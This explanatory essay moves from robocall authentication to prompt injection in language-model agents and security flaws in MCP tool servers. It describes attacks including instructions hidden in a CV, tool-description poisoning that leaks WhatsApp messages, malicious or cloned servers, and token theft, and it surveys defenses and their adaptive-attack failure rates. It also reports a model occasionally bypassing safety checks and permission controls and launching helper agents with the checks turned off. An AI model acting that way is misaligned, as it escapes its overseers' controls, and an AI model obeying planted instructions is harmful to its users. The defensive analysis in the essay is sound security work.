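Defenders of the system put more weight on tracing bad calls after they happen. In its report for 2025, the Governance Authority says that STIR/SHAKEN "was never meant to be a silver bullet" (STI-GA, 2026). It mainly argues that every signature identifies the company that let the call in. Investigators can then go straight to that company instead of asking each company in turn who handed it the call, a process known as traceback. ZipDX, a conference-calling company that campaigns against robocalls, reported that the originating company had signed the call in about 65 percent of tracebacks.

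Even a false A can therefore be useful evidence, because the company that gave it can't easily deny giving it. But this deters companies only if they are then penalized. The FCC's strongest penalty is removal from the Robocall Mitigation Database. Other companies must refuse calls from any company not listed there, so removal in effect disconnects a company from the American telephone network, usually within two business days.

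The FCC has removed more than 1,400 companies from its Robocall Mitigation Database since January 2025, according to Keith (2026), in *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*. This is weaker support for the defenders than the total suggests, because nearly all of the removals came in two batches in August 2025, and both concerned filings. TransNexus' *FCC removes 185 deficient RMD certifications* (2025) describes the first batch, of 185 companies with deficient filings. *FCC Enforcement Action Removes Over 1,200 Providers from Robocall Mitigation Database* (2025), by the law firm Wiley, describes the second, which followed a December 2024 order against more than 2,000 companies with non-compliant filings. Bad filings may well be common among companies that carry illegal calls, but they don't show that a company carried any.

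Signatures can't have exposed most of these companies either, because STI-GA found only 52 possible matches when it compared the 2,000 names with its members. By the end of 2025, only seven companies had faced losing their signing rights after the FCC deleted their filings. Some of the others had a second filing under another name, and some had quickly refiled and returned.

Recent removals fit the defenders' argument better. The FCC removed 14 companies in September 2026 for breaking robocall rules, and one called Mexico IP Phone in October. On November 13 it removed eight more for repeatedly ignoring traceback requests, which companies must answer within 24 hours. Traceback did lead to a penalty in those eight cases, but failure to answer is much easier to prove than complicity in fraud. The 23 companies removed are also a tiny share of the 10,872 with filings in April 2026.

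The Governance Authority can also revoke a company's right to sign, and has done so mainly over money. In 2025 its administrator revoked the rights of 99 companies for unpaid fees and another 99 for not supplying the revenue data that determine the fee. It later reinstated 60 of them. The FCC says the authority has never, on its own initiative, permanently expelled a company for false signatures. The authority replies that companies it confronted over false signatures corrected the problem, some only after temporarily losing their rights.

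Finding the companies responsible no longer seems to be the hardest part of stopping illegal calls. In ZipDX's analysis, 25 carriers accounted for 80 percent of the illegal calls it examined. The National Consumer Law Center described one company, SK Teleco, whose calls investigators had traced many times. The companies that carried those calls knew this and kept accepting them. Signatures can make such a company easier to identify, but its partners still have to give up the revenue from its calls, or a regulator has to make them.

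The FCC's May 2026 proposals target this reluctance. A company would have to check another company's owners, physical address and any recent investigations before accepting its calls, partly so that the people behind a banned company can't just start a new one. The Governance Authority would make similar checks and have to investigate reports of abuse. A general promise like the one Lingo accepted would no longer justify an A. The signing company would need to have assigned the number itself or seen a certificate from the company that did. This follows Lampson and colleagues' rule that a party can't give itself the right to speak for another.

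A companion proposal would make telephone companies collect more information about ordinary customers, including a physical address and a government ID number. Sixteen groups objected that this would undermine privacy, according to the website Techdirt, which describes the plan as an attack on anonymous prepaid phones (Bode, 2026). The FCC's figures are a reason to start with the companies instead, since the database lists fewer than 11,000 of them and the United States has 471 million retail telephone connections.

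## 2022 to 2026: Language models read instructions and content in one stream

Signing a call helps investigators identify which company let it into the network, but it doesn't stop equipment from treating a customer's content as a command. Apart from cases like Simjacker, telephone engineers had mostly eliminated that older fault by 2022, when it reappeared in products built on large language models. Developers combined their own instructions with someone else's text and sent both to the model as a single prompt, which made prompt injection possible.

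Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In a direct injection, the user types something to override the developer's instructions. In an indirect injection, somebody with no access to the product plants text where the model will later read it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a recruiter's software that uses a model to score job applications. One applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so.

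For agents, indirect injection is the bigger worry, because the victim has done nothing unusual and may never notice. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant Copilot that could leak data without the user doing anything. An agent's final answer can look normal after such an attack. Most products keep a log of the agent's actions, but few people read it.

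### Schneier's argument

AT&T sometimes changed its control tones, made them more complicated or tried to keep them secret. According to Schneier, none of this could fix the general problem, because callers could still reach the channel that carried the commands. He traces several older kinds of software attack to the same mixing of data and commands, and expects the defenses against prompt injection to be as piecemeal as AT&T's. Developers can block any attack they know about, but attackers can always write another.

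The telephone companies eventually solved this problem by separating the two channels. Schneier thinks nobody can do this for a language model, because the model is useful partly because data can affect what it does. A telephone switch could connect a call without processing what the callers said, but an assistant has to read an email to answer it. Schneier therefore advises caution about using language models wherever strangers can reach them, and sometimes choosing a narrower system. For example, a program that can only read license plates can't obey a roadside sign telling it to ignore a car. The essay ends with some hope that a researcher will one day work out how to separate instructions from data in language models.

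Schneier writes that SS7 moved the commands between the telephone and the switch to another channel, but it moved only the commands between switches. The digits a customer dialed stayed in-band, so the telephone network relied partly on separation and partly on limits on what a customer's command could do. This affects how far the essay's "cannot separate" holds.

Schneier also describes language models as modifying themselves in response to their input. That is true of training, but when a model reads Anna's mail, the mail affects only what the model produces next, not its stored numbers. Anna needs an invoice's text to affect how much her agent pays, but she doesn't obviously need it to affect whether the agent pays at all, or whether it forwards her mail to a stranger. Much of the research since 2024 tries to allow the first kind of influence without the second.

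A reader of Schneier's blog correctly objected that human assistants get fooled too. CERT.at's *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025) includes a story about a chief executive who forwarded a suspicious email to a secretary with a note like "please handle this". The executive wanted the secretary to check whether the email was genuine, but the secretary followed the email's instructions. Schneier replied that it also matters whether people and machines make the same kinds of mistakes, since we have thousands of years of experience with the human ones. Fooling a model may also have wider effects than fooling one secretary, because the same words may work on every copy of the model.

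### One list of tokens

Before Anna's agent searches her mailbox, its model already has some standing instructions from the developer, known as the system prompt, and Anna's request. The harness then adds the emails. Software breaks all of this into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts them in a single list *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *tₙ*. From that list the model calculates how likely each possible next token is:

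P(*tₙ*₊₁ | *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *tₙ*)

The harness picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. The formula has no separate place for commands, so a request to pay a bill is also a series of tokens produced this way.

Developers use special tokens to mark where the system prompt, the user's words and a tool's output begin, and careful developers prevent outsiders from inserting these tokens. An outsider then can't forge a label the way a blue box forged a tone, but an outsider's text can still influence the model even when it is labeled correctly.

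The reason lies in a calculation called attention, by which most language models combine information from different parts of the text. In simplified form, the result for position *i* is a weighted sum over the tokens the model can see:

*oᵢ* = Σⱼ *aᵢⱼ* *vⱼ*

Here *vⱼ* is the information from token *j* and *aᵢⱼ* is the weight it receives. The weights are positive and add up to 1. Training teaches the model to use the labels, so a label can greatly change how later calculations treat an email. But in the standard design every visible token gets some weight, and no component checks the label before the email's words affect a tool request. Setting the email's weights to zero would not solve this, because the model could not then find the amount on the invoice.

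SQL injection was a similar problem in databases, with a much cleaner solution. An attacker types part of a database command into a field meant for something like a name, and the database runs it. A developer can prevent this by sending the command first, with a placeholder for the name. The database parses the command before it receives the name, so nothing in the name can change the command. CERT.at had not seen an equivalent for language models by December 2025, and pointed out that almost any English text could be an instruction.

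### Training a model to rank its sources

One approach is to train the model to give the labels more weight. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They ranked the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything that arrived through a tool. They generated examples in which a lower-ranking text contained an instruction, and trained the model to follow that instruction if it fitted the higher-ranking ones and to respond as though it weren't there if it conflicted with them.

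This improved the resistance of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to some attacks by up to 63 percent. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to get forbidden answers, rose by more than 30 percent, even though the training had not included any jailbreaks. The model did about as well as before on ordinary tests of ability. The main drawback was that it sometimes refused harmless requests that resembled attacks.

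In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), Hines and colleagues at Microsoft changed the outside text without retraining the model. For example, they put a special character between all the text's words to mark it as data throughout. In their tests, this cut the success rate of indirect attacks from more than 50 percent to under 2 percent, with little effect on how well the model did its tasks.

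Both methods change the odds that a model will obey a stranger's request, but with either one, nothing stops the request if the model wrongly obeys it.

### Giving data a different form

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) works further inside the model. A model first turns every token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Normally the word "delete" has the same embedding in Anna's request and in a stranger's email. ASIDE rotates the embedding by 90 degrees if the word comes from the data, by taking the numbers in pairs and turning each pair (*x*, *y*) into (−*y*, *x*).

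The rotation loses no information, so the model can still learn what each word means. It also marks every token, whereas an ordinary label appears only at the edge of a passage and its influence may fade. The surrounding software chooses which tokens to rotate based on their source, so a stranger can't undo the rotation by choosing different words.

To measure the effect, the researchers hid an unrelated question in the data and checked whether the model answered it. They counted a question only if the model answered it when it appeared among the instructions, so a model couldn't score well just by being unable to answer. After ordinary training with the rotation in place, separation scores rose by at least 12 percentage points on the models they tested, with little or no loss on normal tasks. The models also resisted prompt injections better, even though the researchers had not trained them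 on any.

ASIDE is the closest anybody has come to a separate channel inside the model, but the separation is still weaker than in SS7. A switch on a common-channel trunk had no mechanism for acting on a caller's whistle, whereas a model with ASIDE can reliably tell data from instructions, but whether it acts on that distinction depends on its training. The researchers tested fairly small models on single prompts, so their results provide little evidence about an agent that runs for hours and reads hundreds of pages. Somebody also has to decide what counts as data, which is easy for a web page and harder for an email from Anna's boss.

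### When attackers adapt

Most early defenses did well in their own papers because the researchers tested them on a fixed set of known attacks. A real attacker who fails will try something else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 defenses against attackers who knew how each defense worked and adjusted after every failure. Some of the attacks were automated, and others came from a prize contest with more than 500 participants.

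The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12 defenses, although the originally reported success rates were near zero for the majority. Spotlighting was one of the defenses that failed. Others relied on special training or on a second model that looked for suspicious text. Schneier had warned in 2024 that the second model would need protection from prompt injection too.

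These attackers could make many attempts with nobody watching for them, which a criminal might not be able to do. David C recommends logging an agent's failed requests because an attacker who has to refine an attack will probably fail several times first. But an attacker can often practice on their own copy of a product, where the victim can't see the failures. The results are a good reason to ignore any claim of near-perfect protection that is based on a list of old attacks.

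### Resistance in 2026

Models have become much harder to fool since then. The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, and The Decoder reported the results in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time, rising to 33.6 percent with ten attempts and 63 percent with a hundred. Some rival models failed as much as 92 percent of the time.

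It is interesting to compare these figures with what independent attempts would produce. If each attempt had a separate 4.7 percent chance, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

1 − 0.953^*k*

This gives 38 percent for ten attempts, which is close to the measured figure, but 99 percent for a hundred, which is far too high. Some situations must therefore have been much more resistant than others. Persistence helped attackers a lot, but a hundred attempts still failed in over a third of cases.

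The 2026 results are considerably better:

| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, up to 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, up to 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, direct | about 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, indirect | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI, direct | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI, indirect | 2.87% |

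The Claude figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and the GPT-5.6 figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Cross reports the GPT-6 results as robustness scores of 99.99 and 97.13 percent, and the table subtracts each from 100. The two companies used different tests and counted attempts differently, so the table can't be used to determine whose model is safer.

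OpenAI's results show that indirect attacks work far more often than direct ones. This is probably because the model can refuse a user's instruction that conflicts with the developer's, whereas a planted instruction sits inside material the model needs for its task. Indirect attacks also matter most to someone like Anna, who doesn't want to attack her own agent.

Opus 5's zero is impressive, but 129 scenarios is a small sample. Even if they were a random sample of everything an agent might meet, a true failure rate of up to about 2.3 percent would be consistent with seeing no failures, and attackers don't choose at random. *FrontierBreach*, a test by the security company PromptArmor built around long office tasks such as analyzing a bond portfolio, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but that doesn't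 invalidate the attacks that succeeded.

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on an external test of indirect injection, but also reports that it accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. As happened when telephone companies adopted SS7, a model can get better at ignoring commands hidden in content while getting worse at checking whether the person openly giving a command is authorized to do so.

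A remaining failure rate of 2 or 3 percent matters more when attackers can easily make many attempts. If a planted email worked on 2 percent of agents, an attacker who sent it to 100,000 people would succeed about 2,000 times. Real campaigns could do better or worse, and TechRepublic cautions that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use. But a bank would not accept a payment system that obeyed 2 percent of forged instructions. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

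### A deputy that anybody can confuse

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the comparison with SQL injection has made developers too hopeful about fixing prompt injection. A database treats commands and data differently, so developers can use parameterized queries to keep the two separate. They expect to find an equivalent for language models, apply it everywhere and forget about the problem. But in a language model, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'", and there may never be a complete fix.

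David C suggests a different comparison, with what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its special powers for someone who lacks them. Developers can normally repair such a program, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable" and advises developers to assume that an attacker will sometimes succeed. At worst, the attacker could then do anything that direct access to the agent's tools would allow. If a business can't tolerate that, the job may be unsuitable for a language model.

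The article's most useful rule, which came from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes information from some party, "the privileges it has drops to that of the party". An agent that has read an email from a stranger should be able to do only what Anna would let that stranger do. This is roughly how the telephone network treated the digits customers dialed.

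Ordinary software has to enforce such a rule, because a model confused by an attacker can't be relied on to restrain itself. CERT.at recommends treating the model as a very enthusiastic intern, who might be allowed to propose a calendar entry but not to delete one. It also calls permissions this detailed "horribly complex" to set up. The controls also need to be hard to bypass. In fewer than 0.01 percent of the completions it monitored, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 got around safety checks or broken permission controls, or started helper agents with the checks turned off. No attacker was involved in these cases, and the model was trying to finish the user's task.

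David C fears a repeat of SQL injection, an attack first described in the 1990s. By the time attacks peaked around 2010, many websites relied on databases and few of those sites were protected. Safer defaults made the attacks rare only after a decade of break-ins. Developers are now adding language models to software just as quickly, with no comparable fix to adopt later.

### Making the plan before reading the mail

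The software around a model may be able to keep commands and content apart even if the model can't. In 2023, Willison proposed doing this with two models, one that can use tools but never sees outside text and another that reads outside text but can't use tools. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich developed this idea into a full system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

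Suppose Anna again asks her agent to find the electrician's invoice and pay it. The first model sees only this request and writes a short program:

1. Search the mailbox for the electrician's invoice.
2. Get the amount and the account number from it.
3. Pay that amount to that account.

Ordinary software, called an interpreter, then runs the program. For the second step, it gives the email to the other model, which has no tools and can only fill in the two blanks. The email might also contain an order to forward all of Anna's mail to a stranger. Even if the second model treats the order as genuine, it cannot forward anything. The first model never receives the order, and the program has no step for forwarding mail.

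This closely resembles a database command with gaps for values. The program is the command, and the email can only fill the gaps. CERT.at was right that nobody had found an equivalent inside the model, but one had already existed outside it for several months.

The fixed plan alone is not enough to protect Anna's money. A false invoice can supply a false account number, and the program will pay it as planned. CaMeL therefore also tracks where each value came from and who may see it. Before the interpreter uses a tool, it checks these records against a security policy. A payment policy might allow a transfer to an account Anna has paid before, but require her approval for an account number that came from an email. The system's developers must write these policies, and a policy that is too loose will allow the theft.

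The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a collection of 97 realistic tasks involving email, banking, travel and office chat. An agent using CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks with what the researchers call provable security, while an agent without any defense completed 84 percent. The security is provable in the sense that it follows from the interpreter's rules and doesn't depend on the model recognizing an attack, but it covers only what the policies forbid. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens as a normal agent, which makes each task more expensive.

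Losing seven percentage points seems acceptable for an agent with access to a bank account, but the loss varies by task. CaMeL often does as well as an ordinary agent when the request already makes clear what has to happen. It has trouble when the next step depends on something the agent must read first, for instance when a user asks it to carry out the to-do list in a colleague's email. The first model can't write a program for a list it isn't allowed to see. The percentages also don't measure the burden on the user. Every policy that requires Anna's approval interrupts her, and after twenty harmless requests she may well stop reading them.

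### Which tasks allow separation

Separation works best for tasks that need only facts from a stranger's text, such as paying a known electrician, comparing the prices of three hotels or copying a meeting date into a calendar. Anna decides what will happen, and the text fills in the details. Those details may be false, but she would run the same risk if she did the job herself.

The recruiter's software can work this way too. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes a suitable arrangement, in which a separate run of the model reads each document and returns only a limited answer, such as a score. Ordinary software then ranks the applicants by score. An applicant who hides an instruction in their CV might still get an undeserved high score, but can't lower anyone else's score or make the system send out the other applicants'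 CVs.

If an agent can only show Anna a summary of her mail, an attacker can't make it send or delete anything. The attacker may still be able to make the summary wrong, which CaMeL doesn't try to prevent. Anna might then act on it herself, so her protection depends on how consistently she opens the original before doing anything important.

Other tasks consist of doing what a stranger asks. When a guest writes to a hotel's agent to cancel a booking, the message is a command, and the agent would be useless if it treated all such messages as data. The hotel needs to verify who the guest is and give the agent access only to that guest's booking, rather than separate commands from data. Then even a guest who completely takes over the agent can cancel only their own booking. Willison and Bista's rule fits this case well, provided the hotel can check the guest's identity.

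The hardest tasks are those in which an agent acts on a stranger's instructions using its owner's powers. Anna may tell her agent to deal with everything in her inbox, and some of the emails will contain requests that she would want carried out. The same difficulty arises when an agent acts on the description of an unfamiliar tool or a message from another company's agent. Labels and rotations can't help much, because the agent is supposed to follow some of the instructions in the text, and which ones depends on what Anna would want.

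Programmers meet this problem every day when they ask an agent to install free software, because they usually want it to follow the instructions that come with the software, which a stranger wrote. An agent that refused to follow them couldn't do the job. But the programmer can run the agent on a separate computer with no passwords, private files or access to the company's network, which leaves a malicious author very little to steal.

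## 2024 to 2026: Agents connect to tools run by others

A programmer can try out software on an isolated computer that holds nothing worth stealing. An agent meant to answer someone's mail and book her hotels is of little use there, because it needs her accounts and tools that other companies run. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 so that any AI application could connect to such tools in the same way.

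Developers adopted the Model Context Protocol (MCP) quickly. By July 2026 its main software libraries had almost half a billion downloads a month, according to the open-source project that maintains it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated systems make many of these downloads, so the total doesn't measure how many people use MCP. The tools have also become more powerful. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) cites a study of about 177,000 tools, in which the share that can change something, for instance by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27 to 65 percent between November 2024 and February 2026.

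### How a tool call works

MCP has three parts. The host is the application Anna uses, such as a chat program on her laptop. Inside the host, a small component called a client handles the connection to each outside service. The server is the program at the service's end of the connection, and it may run on Anna's laptop or on another company's computers.

Suppose Anna adds a travel company's server so that her agent can book hotels:

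1. The client asks the server what tools it has. The server replies with a list that gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a form showing what information the tool needs, such as a city and dates.
2. The host puts this list into the model's context, along with Anna's request.
3. The model chooses a tool and fills in the form.
4. The host may show Anna the completed form and ask her to approve it.
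5. The client sends the form to the server, which does the work and returns a result.
6. The host adds the result to the model's context, and the model decides what to do next.

The travel company's words therefore reach the model twice, in the description and in the result. A model can treat most results as information, but it is supposed to act on descriptions. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers these steps, advises developers to state in a tool's description that, for example, a shopping basket expires after 24 hours, so that the model can take this into account. A host can't simply tell its model to ignore descriptions, because the model would then use the tools badly.

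### Five versions in twenty months

The first version of MCP had no rules for logging in to a server. The second, in March 2025, adopted OAuth, a common standard that lets one program use an account on another service without learning the password. When Anna connects her agent to the travel company, her browser opens a login page. She signs in and approves the access, and an authorization server gives her client an access token, a string of characters that the client attaches to each request. The token is a bearer token, meaning that a server accepts it from anyone who presents it.

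A dishonest server could collect such a token and try it elsewhere. In June 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) therefore began requiring clients to name the server they want a token for. Servers can then reject tokens meant for other servers.

In December 2025 Anthropic donated the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund within the Linux Foundation. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded the foundation with support from Google, Microsoft and others (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The donation made it harder for any one company to shape the standard to suit its own interests. But the foundation oversees only the standard, not the servers, which anyone can still publish.

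The fifth version, dated July 28, 2026, is still in force. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists several new login rules. A client must check which authorization server a login response came from, if the response includes that information, and must never use credentials from one authorization server with another. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that this makes a service less likely to accept credentials from elsewhere. The July version also discourages letting clients register with a description they wrote themselves, in favor of a document at a web address, so that the authorization server can judge the client partly by who controls that address. This helps less with programs on Anna's own laptop, where one program can still pose as another.

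The largest change was the end of sessions. Earlier versions let a server identify a returning client by a session number, which a thief could steal and reuse. Now each request has to include everything the server needs. To keep track of Anna's half-finished booking, the travel company can give her agent a reference number, which the agent sends back with the next request. The specification warns that such a number "is a name, not a capability", so a server that requires a login should check each time whether this customer may open this booking. Akamai, a company that sells internet security, also warns that servers should not trust these numbers unchecked, since they now come from the client.

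### What the standard leaves open

Technical standards distinguish between what developers must do and what they should do, and developers may depart from a "should" if they have a good reason. Many of MCP's protections against a dishonest server are only recommendations, or depend on a judgment that the standard leaves to the host:

| Matter | Required | Recommended | Left to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
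| Approving a tool call | Nothing | A person who can refuse the call | When to ask, and how |
| A server's labels for its tools, such as "read-only" | Clients must distrust them unless they trust the server | Nothing | Which servers to trust |
| Changes to the tool list | Nothing | A notice from servers that offer one | Whether to ask the user again |
| Logging in | Where there is a login, servers must reject tokens meant for others | Tokens that expire soon | Whether to have a login at all |

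The November 2025 version of Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) used stronger language, requiring hosts to get the user's explicit consent before using any tool. But it also states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". A server cannot check whether Anna saw a question on her screen, let alone read it.

The optional login is harder to defend. A server that only reports the weather doesn't need one, but developers often extend a simple server later and may forget that anyone can reach it. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from May, raises this possibility. It also found that many implementations have no authentication, but it gives no count, so it is unclear how many of them hold anything valuable. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, writes that many servers with a login still don't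 check whether a token was meant for them, more than a year after this became a requirement.

### Descriptions that give orders

A server's owner can use a tool's description to instruct the model to do something the user never wanted. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. It is a form of prompt injection, but the attacker doesn't have to wait for the agent to read a particular email or web page, because the host delivers the description to the model.

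Invariant Labs, a security company, demonstrated this in 2025 with an agent connected to two servers. One was a trusted server that could read the user's WhatsApp messages. The other offered a harmless-looking "Fact of the Day" tool, whose description manipulated the agent into handing over the user's messages. The second server had no access to WhatsApp itself, so it relied on the agent's access. This is the confused deputy problem that David C described, except that the manipulation came from a tool's description instead of an email.

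Acharya and Gupta cite a larger test, MCPTox, which tried 1,312 malicious cases against tools from 45 real servers. Attacks on o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, succeeded 72.8 percent of the time. Acharya and Gupta suggest that capable models were vulnerable because they were good at following instructions. That explanation is less convincing now that newer and far more capable models resist planted text much better. However, low failure rates on planted emails may not carry over to tool descriptions.

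The demonstration also shows why examining servers one at a time isn't enough. A tool that reads private files and a tool that posts to a public website are each fairly safe alone, but an agent with both can publish the files. Model Context Protocol (2026) wrote in March that the risk "is a property of the session, not of any single server". The travel company can't know what else Anna has connected, and she may add more with a click. Only her host can see the whole combination.

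### Servers that change after approval

In the WhatsApp demonstration, the malicious server gave a harmless description when the user installed it and switched to the poisoned one after its second use, when the user had already approved the server. The NSA warns that an approved server's abilities can often change without anyone asking the user again, and that frequent small updates make a harmful change easy to miss.

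A host can defend against this by storing the description Anna approved and stopping if it changes. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, which sits between agents and servers, works roughly this way. It compares tool definitions with an approved version and blocks a request if one of its own checks fails to run. An operator's signaling firewall has a similar position in a telephone network. But the gateway can compare only the definitions that servers send, and the owner of a remote server can replace the program behind a tool without changing its description.

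A case from 2025 shows that a tool can do things its honest-looking description doesn't disclose. A package called postmark-mcp correctly sent email for AI assistants, but it also added a hidden recipient to the messages. According to BeyondMachines, a security news site, the assistants had no way to detect the extra address. Better separation of commands from content would not have helped, because the model was following its user's instructions and no planted text was involved.

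Koi Security, which analyzed the package, estimated that it affected about 300 organizations. The company assumed that a fifth of 15,000 downloads were in active use, or 3,000 installations, which implies about ten per organization. The one-fifth share and the ten per organization are both guesses, and the true number of organizations could easily be several times higher or lower. Repair also took time, because each organization had to find and remove its own copies, then work out which passwords and documents it had emailed while they were installed.

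### Familiar names

Users often choose a server because it appears in a well-known place or has a well-known name, but neither means that anyone has checked it. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes servers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges. On Windows computers, they installed programs that stole data and took control of the clipboard, which people often use to copy the addresses they send money to. The harm began before the agent's first tool call, so asking the user to approve each call would have come too late.

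By February 2026, according to the security company UpGuard, attackers had cloned a server for the Oura ring, a health tracker. The NSA describes a related weakness, in which software that finds tools by name may load an attacker's tool instead of a legitimate one with a similar name. MCP's specification tells developers not to rely on a server's name to distinguish it from others, because the name is not guaranteed to be unique. In practice, a server's name is an unverified claim by its operator, much like a caller's number was before telephone companies began signing calls.

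Age and popularity aren't good evidence of safety either. The NSA notes that many popular servers no longer have active maintainers, and Acharya and Gupta point out that an attacker may claim the name of an abandoned one. The NSA recommends that organizations review each server's code, run servers on their own machines where possible, and keep an internal list of those their staff may use. This is sensible for a bank or a ministry, but Anna has no one to review code for her and would probably judge a server by its name.

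### Whoever holds the token

The best-documented case of 2026 involved Mittwald, a German web host whose MCP server let customers manage their sites through AI assistants. Martin (2026) reports in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* that an attacker used a flaw in that server to compromise 56 customer projects. The attacker went unnoticed for eight days. Mittwald disclosed the breach on November 7.

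In *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*, the security engineer Marc David (2026) explains that the attacker had read the session tokens of customers who used the server. A stolen token worked without a password. Checking which company a token was meant for would probably not have helped, because the attacker apparently used the tokens at the company that already accepted them. David recommends tokens with narrower permissions, which might have limited the damage, along with better logs and a security review before launch.

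When Mittwald disclosed the breach, it was still unclear whether the flaw was in the company's own code or in open-source MCP software that others also use. A flaw in the shared software would be much more serious. Mittwald also believed that the attacker had used AI tools, because some steps came only seconds apart. That is weak evidence, since an ordinary script can work just as fast.

Shared software has had such flaws. *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (The Hacker News, September 2026) reported that a malicious server could redirect part of the login process and take a user's credentials. The flaw was in the official MCP library for Python, so even a careful developer who used the recommended software could have exposed users. The maintainers have released corrected versions, but each application is safe only once its developer installs one.

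Similar thefts occur without MCP. On April 19, 2026, Vercel, another web hosting company, announced that attackers had gained unauthorized access. According to Obot's *Strengthening MCP Security Against Cascading AI Breaches*, they got in through an AI tool that Vercel employees had connected to their work accounts with OAuth. Obot, which sells software for managing such connections, stresses that Vercel's own systems did not fail. That is true in a sense, but when employees give a tool access to company accounts, the company's security also depends on the tool's.

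### Tokens and rented telephone access

A stolen token works much like a rented Global Title, because the server assumes that whoever holds the token speaks for the user.

Unlike Mittwald's customers, an operator that leased out a Global Title had agreed to it and earned money from it. The customers gained nothing from the theft and had every reason to help end it. Handing a token on is closer to leasing. If the travel company passed Anna's token to an airline, the airline might believe it was dealing with Anna. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids this. A server that needs another service must get a separate token for it, so that the other service can see who is asking.

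Tokens often allow far more than the task requires. The NSA describes a GitHub server whose users gave it access to all their code, private and public. Malicious tools could then read private code and publish it without the owner's knowledge. Global Titles had the same fault. A company that rented one to send appointment reminders could often also use it to look up people's locations. OAuth can divide permissions more finely than SS7 could, but only if the service offers narrow permissions and the user doesn't accept the widest.

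MCP differs most clearly from SS7 in how easily problems can be fixed. Anna's host can disconnect a suspicious server in a second, and she loses only one tool. An operator that cut off a foreign partner would have left its own customers without service in that country. MCP's maintainers can also change the standard faster than telephone engineers could. They have tightened its login rules four times since 2024 (Dhamsania, 2026, *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*), whereas the protection that 3GPP specified for SS7 messages in 2001 was still not in ordinary use thirteen years later. Many developers also use the same few MCP libraries, so one corrected version can protect many applications at once.

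This advantage has limits. Dhamsania warns that older servers may not have kept up with the new rules, and the July version still allows the old registration method because some authorization servers don't support the new one. SS7 had the same difficulty with older networks, though MCP's maintainers can remove a discouraged feature after only twelve months. Anna can also disconnect a server only if she knows something is wrong. Mittwald took eight days to notice its attacker, and disconnecting a tool doesn't bring back mail it has already copied.

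### Defenses in use

Acharya and Gupta compared 12 defenses against a list of 23 kinds of attack and found that none covered more than 34 percent of them. They estimate that their own combined design would cover 91 percent, or about 21 of the 23. The percentages measure how many kinds of attack a defense addresses, not how often it stops them, and they give rare attacks the same weight as common ones. Still, the low scores are a good reason to use several defenses together.

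One of the 12 is a scanner called MCP-Guard, which reached about 90 percent accuracy in testing but may be less useful than that figure suggests. If 1 percent of 10,000 tools were malicious, and the scanner were right 90 percent of the time about both harmless and malicious ones, it would catch 90 of the 100 malicious tools. It would also flag 990 harmless ones, so only one warning in twelve would be correct. A company with a security team might accept that, but most people would soon ignore the warnings.

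Organizations can limit what a compromised tool can do without first recognizing that it is compromised. The NSA recommends running each tool in a sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps it away from other files and programs, and allowing it to contact only approved internet addresses. Organizations can also centrally manage which servers their employees' agents may use. The official extension for this became stable in 2026, according to Model Context Protocol. None of these measures helps if an approved server is dishonest and already holds the data it needs.

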